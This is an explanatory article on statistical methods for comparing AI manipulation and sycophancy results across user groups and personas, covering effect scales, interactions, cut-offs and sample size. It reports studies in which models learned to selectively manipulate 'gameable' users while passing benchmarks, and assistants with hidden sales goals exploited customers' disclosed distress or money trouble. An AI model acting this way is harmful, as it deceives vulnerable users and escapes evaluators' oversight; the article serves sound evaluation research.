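# Statistical pitfalls in comparing AI manipulation results across user groups and personas

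## What is being compared when one group of users is called more vulnerable?

Evaluations of AI manipulation test whether a language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini) changes what people think or do by bypassing their judgement. Some researchers give a model a single overall score. Others break the results down by country, age, education or state of mind, and conclude that certain users are more vulnerable than the rest. That conclusion is harder to support than it looks, because "vulnerable" can refer to several different measurements, and it takes more data to estimate a difference between groups than an average.

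Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction: rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they withstand scrutiny, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information so that scrutiny fails. For example, showing a customer that the cheaper phone tariff fits her usage is rational persuasion, while inventing a deadline to stop her comparing tariffs is manipulation. The distinction also matters legally because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act bans practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities when significant harm is likely.

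A user group is a set of real people who share a trait, such as an age band or a country. A persona is a written description of a user. Researchers may show the persona to the model under test, or they may have a second language model, called a simulated user, play that person in conversation. So "older users" can mean 900 people over 65 in one report and a written description of a retired person in another.

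### Three quantities behind one word

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Researchers usually measure it as the share of replies that contain at least one tactic from a list, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. A higher share in conversations with elderly users is a finding about how the model treats them, and it doesn't show whether the tactics worked.

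A user group's susceptibility is how far a model's conversation moves its members, compared with similar people in a control condition who do not meet the tested persuasion. This is what people ordinarily mean by vulnerability. The same quantity, taken over everyone, is the model's efficacy. Good arguments can shift beliefs as well as manipulation can, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". A group whose beliefs shift a lot may therefore be paying attention to evidence rather than being gullible.

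In sycophancy, unlike manipulation, the model gives way to the user. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found no consistent definition in the research, which applies the word to agreeing with false claims, excessive praise and withholding corrective feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrow it to inappropriate agreement, meaning that the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction. This narrower definition matters when comparing groups, because a raw count of agreement will make the model look more sycophantic towards a persona whose script contains more true statements.

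Maltbie and Raval (2026), in *Intersectional Sycophancy*, compared models on this quantity across 768 conversations with 128 personas that varied in race, age, gender and confidence. Hispanic personas received the highest sycophancy scores. The scores measure how readily the models validated false claims when a user came across as Hispanic. They are not based on any Hispanic person's beliefs, so they are not evidence that Hispanic people are easier to manipulate.

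A model's propensity to manipulate can also be higher with the less susceptible group. In an invented example, a model uses manipulative tactics in 5% of its conversations with group A and 20% of those with group B, and a manipulative conversation shifts A's choices by 8 percentage points and B's by 2. The average shift over all conversations is 0.4 points in both groups (0.05 × 8 and 0.20 × 2). An evaluation that records only the final shift will therefore find no difference, even though group A is more susceptible and group B is targeted more often. Akbulut and colleagues found empirically that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well the model changed minds.

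### Three kinds of study

In a randomised experiment with people, researchers randomly assign participants either to talk to the model or to a control condition. Akbulut and colleagues ran one with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which the control participants read information cards instead of chatting. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the conversation. Of the three designs, only this one can measure susceptibility. Researchers can also measure propensity from the transcripts, and sycophancy if they score for it. The drawbacks are that researchers must recruit participants and face ethical limits on how much harm they may risk causing.

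Conversations with simulated users avoid both problems. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios. A language model plays users with specific profiles and psychological vulnerabilities, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's replies) looks for the strategies. Personas can also be based on existing dialogues. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses a language model to extract profiles of values and emotional stance from ethically sensitive dialogues, then lets the simulated user's emotions escalate over the conversation. Simulated users are well suited to studying propensity and sycophancy, particularly tactics that take several turns to develop. They cannot directly measure susceptibility, because when a simulated user "changes its mind", only another model's output has changed. The papers are fairly open about this. *Breakdowns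 in Conversational AI* states that its simulator is meant to provide controlled input, not to replicate real users in full fidelity.

Fixed prompts with a user description attached are simpler still. The researcher writes the message in advance, varies only what it discloses about the user, and scores the model's reply. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios, each a choice between two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended with no sales goal, then added a goal of selling the other option to its hidden instructions. They wrote the customer's messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, for instance "Money is extremely tight for me right now" against "Money is not an issue for me right now." In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take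 a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples without the goal, but with the goal it cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

Fixed prompts give clean comparisons of propensity and sycophancy because every model receives the same words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models for sycophancy with 3,298 prepared messages and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Fixed prompts can't show what the user does next. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what the assistant says, not whether customers follow it.

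### What an average hides

If a model encourages harmful behaviour in 2% of its conversations on average, it might do so at random with any user, or it might do so every time with one user in fifty and never with the other forty-nine.

The second pattern has appeared in the laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to win its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In their therapy setting, a simulated user described a problem such as gambling or smoking, the model replied, and a language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those labels,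 then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

The paper calls some users "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics can get them to give positive feedback. Their background notes described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habit. The other users' notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users and kept giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The team's summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, adds that the vulnerable users fared about equally badly whatever their share of the population. It suggests this is because the absolute number of examples matters more than the fraction.

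The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, plausibly because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered its manipulative behaviour.

Breaking the results down by group would help only if the evaluator chose the right groups. In a follow-up, Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of gullibility and made the two kinds of user differ only in their favourite colour. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original version. An evaluation split by age and country would have missed this. In another variant, half the users were gameable and the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others,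 so it was still selective but made many misjudgements.

All of this is evidence about propensity. The researchers used only simulated users and wrote the vulnerability into them, so the experiment cannot show who is vulnerable in real life or how many people are. They argue that the result matters as long as some small fraction of people would reward a model this way, which seems a reasonable threshold.

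*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) is the closest later replication. It adapted three of the settings, trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters with a different training method, and measured the gap in harmful replies between gameable and non-gameable users. The models learned to exploit gameable users, but the extent depended on model size, and the direction of that relationship varied by setting. In the therapy setting, larger models showed smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (−1 would be a perfectly reversed ordering). Larger models showed larger gaps when users asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice (+0.81) and in the political-questions setting (+0.72).

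Further tests traced the reversal to two features of the set-up. Larger models grew more cautious when instructed to act as therapists, but they were also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and catering to it. The correlations are based on 11 models, all small by current standards. Also, half of the users were gameable, so the finding about a 2% minority still rests on the original experiment.

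Evidence from real feedback is milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained partly to attract "Love" reactions from users. In the most aggressively trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had tended to give that reaction to affectionate sign-offs. The model exploited its feedback without targeting particular users.

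### The statistics of a difference between groups

Reporting results by group avoids the problem with the average, but each group's figure rests on fewer people, and chance alone will make the figures differ. In an invented experiment with 2,000 people, half are under 65 and half are older. Within each age group, 500 people chat with a model that promotes an expensive phone contract and 500 read a neutral leaflet. The table shows the share who then choose the contract.

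| User group | Control arm | Persuasion arm | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 65 and over | 30% | 46% | +16 points |

The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the persuasion arm and the control arm. The interaction is the difference between two groups' treatment effects, here 16 − 10 = 6 points. A claim that older people are more susceptible is a claim about the interaction. Researchers testing it check whether the treatment effect varies with age, which they call the moderator.

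Another 500 people recruited in the same way would not give exactly 40% again. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a share *p* among *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.2 points for the 40% and 2.0 points for the 30%. When one estimate is subtracted from another, the squares of their standard errors add up, so the younger group's treatment effect has a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.0²), or 3.0 points. The older group's is also about 3.0. The interaction combines the uncertainty of all four cells, so its standard error is 4.3 points.

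A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval runs from 4 to 16 points for the younger group and from 10 to 22 for the older group, so the model clearly influenced both. The interval for the interaction runs from −2 to 14, so older people might be far more susceptible than younger ones, or very slightly less.

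The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. For the interaction it is about 0.16, above the usual 0.05 threshold for "statistical significance". A high p-value does not show that the two groups are equally susceptible, and it is not the probability that they are.

The same arithmetic works when the outcome is a model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues counted how often replies used the situation a customer had disclosed to push the sale. They measured how much the hidden goal increased this after the vulnerable sentence, then subtracted the increase after the matched control sentence, so their result is an interaction. Across nine open-source models that received the goal openly in their instructions, it was 6.7 points for emotional distress (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 8.2) and 10.4 points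 for money trouble (8.3 to 12.4). For customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject it was −3.4, meaning that the goal increased the use of that admission less than the use of its opposite. Having nobody to talk to made no detectable difference. Combining all four groups into a single category of "vulnerable customers" would have hidden these differences. The intervals are narrow because the results are averaged over hundreds of scenarios. They express uncertainty about scenarios, so a new set of the same kind should give similar figures, but they don't show what real customers in distress would buy.

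## How does the choice of scale change the size and direction of a difference?

In the invented phone-contract experiment, both age groups started at 30% without persuasion, so the group that ended higher had moved further. Real user groups seldom start at the same rate. When their starting rates differ, which group looks more susceptible can depend on how the effect is measured, even if every calculation is correct.

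### Four measures of an effect

Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B choose the expensive contract without persuasion, and 30% of A and 50% of B choose it after talking to the model. Let *p*₀ be the share in the control arm and *p*₁ the share in the persuasion arm. Epidemiologists call such a share a risk, even when the outcome is good.

| Measure | Formula | Group A (10% to 30%) | Group B (30% to 50%) |
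|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | 20 points | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The groups are equally susceptible by the risk difference, and A is more susceptible by both ratios.

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, so a share of 30% gives odds of 0.43 and a share of 50% gives odds of 1. Readers often take an odds ratio of 3.9 to mean "3.9 times as likely", which is roughly right only when the outcome is rare. Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. In their finance study, 49% of participants who talked to a model that had been told to manipulate them moved markedly further towards the fund they already preferred, compared with 17% in the control condition. The odds ratio is 4.8, but the share is 2.9 times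 as large.

Risk ratios depend on which outcome the researcher counts. When the researcher counts people who decline the contract, the share falls from 90% to 70% in group A (a ratio of 0.78) and from 70% to 50% in group B (0.71), so B now looks more affected. Odds ratios don't have this problem, because counting the opposite outcome replaces each one with its reciprocal.

For ratings, such as belief on a scale from 0 to 100, the usual measure is the standardised mean difference, (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s*. Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average ratings in the two arms, and *s* is the standard deviation, the spread of individual ratings around their average. A shift of 10 points is 0.5 standard deviations in a group with *s* = 20 and 0.4 in a group with *s* = 25. The more varied group looks less susceptible, although its average rating shifted by the same amount. Dividing both groups' shifts by the same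 *s* avoids this.

### Interactions that vanish or reverse

The interaction in the table is zero on the difference scale but not on the ratio scales. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that whenever both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two kinds of scale. If persuasion adds the same amount *d* to both groups, each group's risk ratio is 1 + *d*/*p*₀, so the ratios differ because the groups' baselines *p*₀ differ. So if a model persuades people at all and two groups start from different baselines, an evaluator who tries both scales and reports the more striking result will always be able to describe one group as more susceptible.

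Changing the scale can also reverse the direction of a difference. In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, non-smokers have a risk of 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it, while smokers have a risk of 0.95% without exposure and 4.50% with it. The increase for smokers is much larger in percentage points (3.55 against 0.56) but smaller as a ratio (4.7 against 6.1).

Akbulut and colleagues' published counts contain a similar case. When the model was told to manipulate, 62.3% of finance participants staked bonus money on their investment strategy, against 52.1% of controls. In the public-policy study, 14.7% gave money to a campaigning organisation, against 12.1% of controls. The finance effect is about four times as large in percentage points (10.3 against 2.6) but slightly smaller as a ratio (1.20 against 1.22). These are two tasks rather than two user groups, and the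 public-policy increase was not statistically significant, but the arithmetic would be the same in a comparison of two countries.

Some interactions keep their direction on every scale. Switching from shares to logarithms or odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others but never changes the order of the values. If group A moves from 20% to 50% and group B from 25% to 40%, A's move covers the whole of B's, so it is larger on all of these scales. In general, the direction holds when the group that starts lower, or level, ends higher. It also holds when persuasion moves the groups in opposite directions. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, give a medical example in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (risk ratio 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

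Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. Loftus (1978) raised the problem for psychology in *On interpretation of interactions*, arguing that a response probability is interesting only as a sign of something underneath it, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, apply this argument to research on forgetting and ageing, where removable interactions do not allow unambiguous conclusions about the underlying psychological processes. A two-by-two table contains three effects: persuasion, group and their interaction. According to the full title of *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three is "always uninterpretable", which provides a quick check.

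Dismissing every removable interaction would be too strict. Berrington de González and Cox note that true reversals are rare, and that a researcher who accepted only reversals would overlook interactions of practical importance. They also warn against removing an interaction by switching to a scale that nobody can interpret.

### The case for differences and the case for ratios

The argument for the additive scale, which measures effects as differences, is that it shows how many people are affected. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. An evaluator who can shield only 100 users from a manipulative model would likewise protect more people by choosing the group with the larger difference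 in risk.

The prevailing view in public health is that the additive scale is better suited to public health and clinical decisions. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, which described this view as a consensus in 2007. *Distributional interaction* credits Darroch, and Rothman and Greenland, with a persuasive argument for also using the additive scale to assess whether two causes reinforce each other.

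The argument for ratios depends on how causes combine. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on how neurodevelopmental disorders emerge, accepts the additive scale for public health but argues for a multiplicative model when causes act in sequence, with early risk factors making some people vulnerable to later ones. Persuasion may work similarly. Suppose customers must consider a contract before accepting it, and the model triples the acceptance rate among those who consider it, from 20% to 60%. If half of group A and 90% of group B consider it, purchases rise from 10% to 30% in A and from 18% to 54% in B. The risk ratio is 3.0 in both groups, which correctly shows that the model is equally persuasive to anyone who considers the contract. The risk differences of 20 and 36 points are also correct, because a larger share of B ends up with unwanted contracts.

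The difference is the better default for a claim about who is at greater risk of harm. A ratio can support a claim about psychological resistance, but the researcher needs some evidence for the assumed stages. VanderWeele and Knol recommend examining both scales, which at least lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

### Belief scales with a top and a bottom

Ratings from 0 to 100 also limit how far a person can move. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points. If a model's arguments would otherwise push everyone up by 20 points, a group that starts at 60 will shift by 20 and a group that starts at 90 will shift by 10. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same limit at the bottom of the scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, lists bounded scales among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear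 depending on scaling decisions. The smaller shift may accurately reflect what the model did, since a person who is nearly convinced already has little left to be persuaded of, but it isn't evidence that the person is good at resisting persuasion.

One remedy is to divide each person's shift by the room left to move. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated persuasion tests, one of which scores the change in stance this way. On a scale that ends at 100, moving from 60 to 80 uses half of the available 40 points, and moving from 90 to 95 uses half of the available 10, so both score 0.5. But near the end of the scale, tiny movements get large scores. If one person stays at 60 and another goes from 98 to 100, their average score is also 0.5, although together they moved only 2 of a possible 42 points. A group with many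 people near 100 can therefore look highly susceptible because a few of them accidentally moved the slider slightly.

The nine tests used very different scales. One counted dollars donated, another measured a change in intention from −6 to +6, and several recorded success rates. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the tests only by how they ranked 15 models, and found weak agreement (an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be identical rankings). Ranking avoids the problem of different units but discards the size of every gap between models. The researchers tentatively attribute the disagreement more to the tasks than to the scoring.

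Even in the middle of a scale, 10 points may not always represent the same amount of belief. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) gives the example of a training programme that adds the same sum to everyone's earnings. Its effect is constant in earnings but not in their logarithm. Dollars have a natural meaning, but belief scores are closer to the paper's other example, test scores, for which no scale is clearly the right one. Standard regression treats the steps on a response scale as equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) offers a way to test how much a result depends on that assumption, by calculating the smallest departure from equal steps that would overturn the result. If slightly uneven steps would reverse a difference between groups, that difference is a weak basis for calling one of them vulnerable.

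### How cut-offs create differences

Many evaluations convert a rating into success or failure. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, count a belief as strengthened if the participant moves at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, so participants need to move more points if they start further from that end. Suppose everyone in two groups moves up by 15 points. The group that starts at 60 needs to reach 80, halfway to 100, but only reaches 75, so its success rate is 0%. The group that starts at 75 needs to reach 87.5 and gets to 90, so its success rate is 100%.

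When a study counts how many people cross the midpoint of a scale, the result depends on where they started. After a 15-point increase, someone who started at 45 has crossed 50 and counts as having changed sides, while someone who started at 20 has not. A group of moderates will therefore tend to look susceptible on a measure of changed sides, and a group with strong views will tend to look susceptible on a measure of strengthened beliefs.

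Even if both groups start at the same score and shift by the same average amount, more people in one group can pass a cut-off if that group's reactions vary more. Suppose everyone starts at 60 and the average shift is 15 points in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. If the shifts are normally distributed, about 16% of A and 31% of B move the 20 points needed to pass. Subtracting the control arm's pass rate barely narrows this gap. If control shifts average zero with the same spreads, almost nobody in A and about 2% of B pass, which leaves treatment effects of about 16 and 29 percentage points.

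Cut-offs make sense when crossing the threshold has consequences of its own, as when a voter changes sides or a customer signs a contract. Otherwise, researchers should report the average shift first, along with the distribution of starting points and shifts. If they report a cut-off, repeating the analysis with a few other cut-offs will show whether the difference between groups depends on the one they chose.

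### When equal ratings do not mean equal beliefs

Groups can also differ in how they use a rating scale. Some people readily choose the ends of the scale (extreme response style), while others stay near the middle (moderate response style). Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read (acquiescence). A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying belief give the same answers on average, regardless of group.

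In a simple model, a person's answer to a question is *x* = *τ* + *λb* + error, where *b* is the underlying belief, *τ* (the intercept) is how high the group tends to answer regardless of belief, and *λ* (the loading) is how far its answers move when the belief moves. If acquiescence adds 10 points to every answer in one group, it raises the control and persuasion arms equally and cancels out of the treatment effect. A difference in *λ* does not cancel. If each point of belief moves group B's ratings by only 0.6 points, a true shift of 20 appears as 12. Comparing how strongly two groups believe something therefore requires equal intercepts and loadings, whereas comparing their average treatment effects mainly requires equal loadings. If the outcome is defined by a cut-off, the extra 10 points matter too, because they can move a person across it.

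The standard test is a multi-group factor analysis. Researchers ask several questions about the same belief and fit one model to all groups at once, first letting the loadings (*λ*) and intercepts (*τ*) differ between groups. They then force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts, and check at each step whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. This test can't be used on a single slider. It can also miss a group that compresses its answers to every question equally, because the compression can appear in the model as less variation in the group's beliefs.

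Anchoring vignettes can help researchers adjust for differences in how groups use a rating scale. All participants rate the same short descriptions of other people, such as a mild supporter of a policy and a passionate one. If group A places the two 30 points apart and group B places them 18 apart, B is using about 0.6 of A's range, and the researcher can adjust for this if both groups understood the descriptions in the same way. The simplest check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is to reverse some questions. A person who agrees both that a policy should pass and that it should fail is not reporting a belief about the policy. Researchers can avoid rating styles altogether by measuring choices, such as whether a participant signs a contract.

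### Judging whether a difference is large

The most useful figure is the absolute difference with its confidence interval. In the phone-contract experiment, the treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger in the older group than in the younger group (confidence interval −2 to 14). Among a million older customers, that is 60,000 more contracts than if the treatment effect had been the same as in the younger group, but the data are compatible with anything from 20,000 fewer to 140,000 more.

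Before seeing the results, researchers should also choose the smallest difference worth acting on and give a reason for it, such as the cost of a safeguard. If they choose 5 points, an interval from 6 to 12 indicates a difference that matters, and one from 0.5 to 3 indicates a difference that is probably real but too small to act on. The interval from −2 to 14 doesn't settle whether there is a difference or whether it is large enough to act on. Equivalence tests can formally show that a difference is smaller than the chosen threshold.

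Researchers should also compare the gap between group averages with the spread within each group. Suppose beliefs shift by an average of 8 points in group A and 12 in group B, and the shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 in both. A randomly chosen member of B then moves further than a randomly chosen member of A only 56% of the time. Part of the spread is noise in the ratings, so true susceptibility varies less between people than the measured shifts do. Ignoring that noise, about 14% of A and 18% of B moved by more than 30 points. If the groups are the same size, a developer who protected only group B would miss about 42% of the people whom the model moved that far.

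## How many participants, personas and conversations does a comparison need?

The phone-contract experiment had 2,000 participants, but its confidence interval for the difference between the age groups ran from −2 to 14 points. A sample is large enough if it gives the study enough power, which is the probability of finding a statistically significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a significance threshold of 5%. A study that reaches this target for the average effect of persuasion usually falls well short of it for a difference between groups.

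### The cost of an interaction

To have 80% power, a study needs a standard error small enough that the true difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, 80% of estimates will pass it.

Suppose about half of people make the choice being studied, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25 in every cell, and researchers divide *N* people equally between a persuasion arm and a control arm. The squared standard error of the treatment effect is then 0.25/(*N*/2) + 0.25/(*N*/2), or 1/*N*. Detecting a 10-point effect therefore takes (2.8/0.10)² = 784 people.

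Testing an interaction between two groups of equal size splits the sample into four cells of *N*/4 people. The squared standard error is 4 × 0.25/(*N*/4), or 4/*N*, so detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference between two equal-sized conditions. Halving the interaction to be detected quadruples the number again. If one group makes up a share *q* of the sample, the squared standard error is 1/(*Nq*(1 − *q*)), which grows quickly as *q* shrinks.

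| Difference to detect | Share of smaller group | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point treatment effect, all participants | – | 784 |
| 10-point interaction | 50% | 3,136 |
| 10-point interaction | 10% | 8,711 |
| 5-point interaction | 50% | 12,544 |
| 5-point interaction | 10% | 34,844 |

Researchers can avoid losing statistical power to a small group by recruiting extra members of it until the groups are equal, then weighting the results when they calculate an average for the whole population. Leaving the group sizes to chance risks lower power, a problem that *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* examines for clinical trials. If researchers plan for equal groups with 80% power but the smaller group turns out to be 20% of the sample, power falls to about 61%.

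*Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*, which describes a trial for back pain, gives the rough rule that detecting an interaction requires no larger sample than detecting the main effect if the interaction is about twice as large. The formula above gives the same result. If the average effect is 10 points and the interaction is 20, persuasion must shift one group by 20 points and the other by nothing. A study sized for its average effect can therefore reliably detect a difference between two groups of equal size only when persuasion has little or no effect on one of them.

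More typical cases require large samples. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a hypothetical breast cancer trial that needs 120 patients per arm to detect a treatment effect. Detecting a difference in that effect between low-grade and high-grade tumours requires 449 per arm, even if the treatment is assumed to have no effect on low-grade tumours.

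Trial planners sometimes overlook that detecting a difference in effects between groups takes more participants than detecting an overall effect of the same size. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* describes a fertility trial with about 860 participants and states that it has sufficient power to detect a 10-point difference in treatment effects between two groups of patients. But its calculation is for a 10-point treatment effect in everyone. With equal groups, the power to detect a 10-point difference in effects would be about 32%, and the difference would have to be about 19 points for the power to reach 80%.

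The phone-contract experiment has the same weakness. If the true interaction is 6 points, its power is about 29%, and it would need roughly 7,900 people to reach 80%. When power is low, significant estimates also tend to be too large. With a standard error of 4.3 points, an estimate has to exceed 8.4 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would overstate a true difference of 6 points by at least 40%.

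Measuring beliefs before the conversation as well as after can reduce the number of participants needed. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). Detecting the 10-point interaction between equal groups then takes about 1,600 people instead of 3,136, assuming the adjustment works equally well in every cell.

### When a study finds no difference

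A common mistake is to test each group separately and infer that the groups differ because only one result is significant. Suppose persuasion shifts group A by 10 points and group B by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The effect is significant in A (p = 0.01) but not in B (p = 0.13). However, the difference between the two effects (the interaction) is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is little evidence that the groups differ. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomised trials, warns against comparing separate tests and recommends estimating the difference with a confidence interval. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used a test of interaction.

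The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant interaction as evidence that groups are equal. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a system that screens videos for harmful content. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe videos with no identifiable language and 4 of 46 safe videos in English. The gap of 7.97 percentage points was not significant, and one error fewer in the smaller group would have erased it. The audit estimates that this comparison had about 11% power, and that only a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points would have given 80%.

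A null result is more informative when researchers state the smallest effect they could have detected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tests whether talking to a language model changes people's values, with 200 participants in four conditions. Beside every null result, it reports the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting. For a comparison of two conditions with 50 people each, this is about 0.56 standard deviations. If the same 100 people also belonged to two equal user groups, the smallest detectable difference in the effect between groups would be twice as large, about 1.12 standard deviations. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents leak private information, reports that its main study of 117 cases can detect differences of 11.7 points. It treats comparisons between types of failure, which have 18 to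 75 cases each, as descriptive only.

To show that two groups are similar, researchers need an equivalence test. With 5 points as the smallest difference worth acting on, they test two hypotheses: that the true interaction is 5 points or more, and that it is −5 points or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they have evidence that the difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction. In practice this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.)

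The 90% interval for the phone-contract experiment runs from −1 to 13 points, so the experiment can't rule out a difference as large as 13 points. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) proposes reporting the largest difference the data can't rule out whenever a comparison between a model and its retrained version shows no change.

Demonstrating equivalence takes at least as many participants as demonstrating a difference. With equal groups, outcomes near 50% and a true interaction of exactly zero, a study needs about 13,700 people for an 80% chance of showing that the interaction is below 5 points. If the true interaction is 2 points, it needs about 27,500. Few manipulation studies will be large enough to show that two user groups are equally susceptible, so most null results should be reported as inconclusive.

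### Power audits in clinical AI

Researchers in clinical AI have begun to check how many of their subgroup comparisons have enough data. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, to find patient groups where one model was noticeably better than the other at telling who would die. The test data covered about 50,000 admissions. A required sample size could be calculated for 156 patient groups, and 57 of them met it. The share of groups that were large enough was 75.0% for those defined by one trait, such as age, 31.3% for combinations of two traits, and zero for combinations of three.

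Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest vulnerability score in that audit, but the group of 581 people was too small to support a firm conclusion. Simulations also showed that the standard tests are unreliable in very small groups. With 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure detected a difference in 60.6% of simulated datasets, about twice the rate that large-sample theory predicted. The predictions became reasonably accurate at about 200 patients.

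Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited medical prediction models on synthetic patients, for whom they knew the true disparities. They calculated that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates takes about 8,000 patients per group. None of their 78 groups was that large, and the median group had 308. The 8,000 figure is doubtful, because another column of the same table implies that about 1,000 would be enough. The median group is too small by either estimate.

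Roy and colleagues' analysis by trait is more useful. For each of 15 traits, they compared the observed gap with the smallest gap they could expect to detect given the number of ill patients in the smallest group. For 12 traits, the observed gap was below this threshold. The thresholds seem too strict, since 10 of those 12 traits still produced significant results in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. Age produced no significant result in any disease. Its average gap was 11 points against a threshold of 33, and they rightly do not conclude that the models treat all ages alike.

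Experiments on manipulation are much smaller than these hospital databases. An evaluator who divides 2,000 participants by three age bands, three countries and three levels of education has 27 groups averaging 74 people, or 37 in each arm. With outcomes near 50%, the evaluator can reliably detect only a treatment effect of about 33 percentage points or more within a group that size, and detecting a difference in effects between two such groups is harder still.

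### What counts as one observation with simulated users

A researcher can run thousands of conversations with simulated users overnight, but repeated conversations with the same persona resemble each other. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating a model's repeated responses as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Which unit counts as independent depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model manipulates one persona in one scenario, each conversation is an independent observation. If the claim is about older users as the model perceives them, the independent unit is the persona, and the evaluator needs a sample of older personas. Generalising to new situations requires a sample of scenarios too. The same reasoning applies to rewordings. Kaplan tested models with 30 questions, each worded six ways, and counted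 30 independent units instead of 180.

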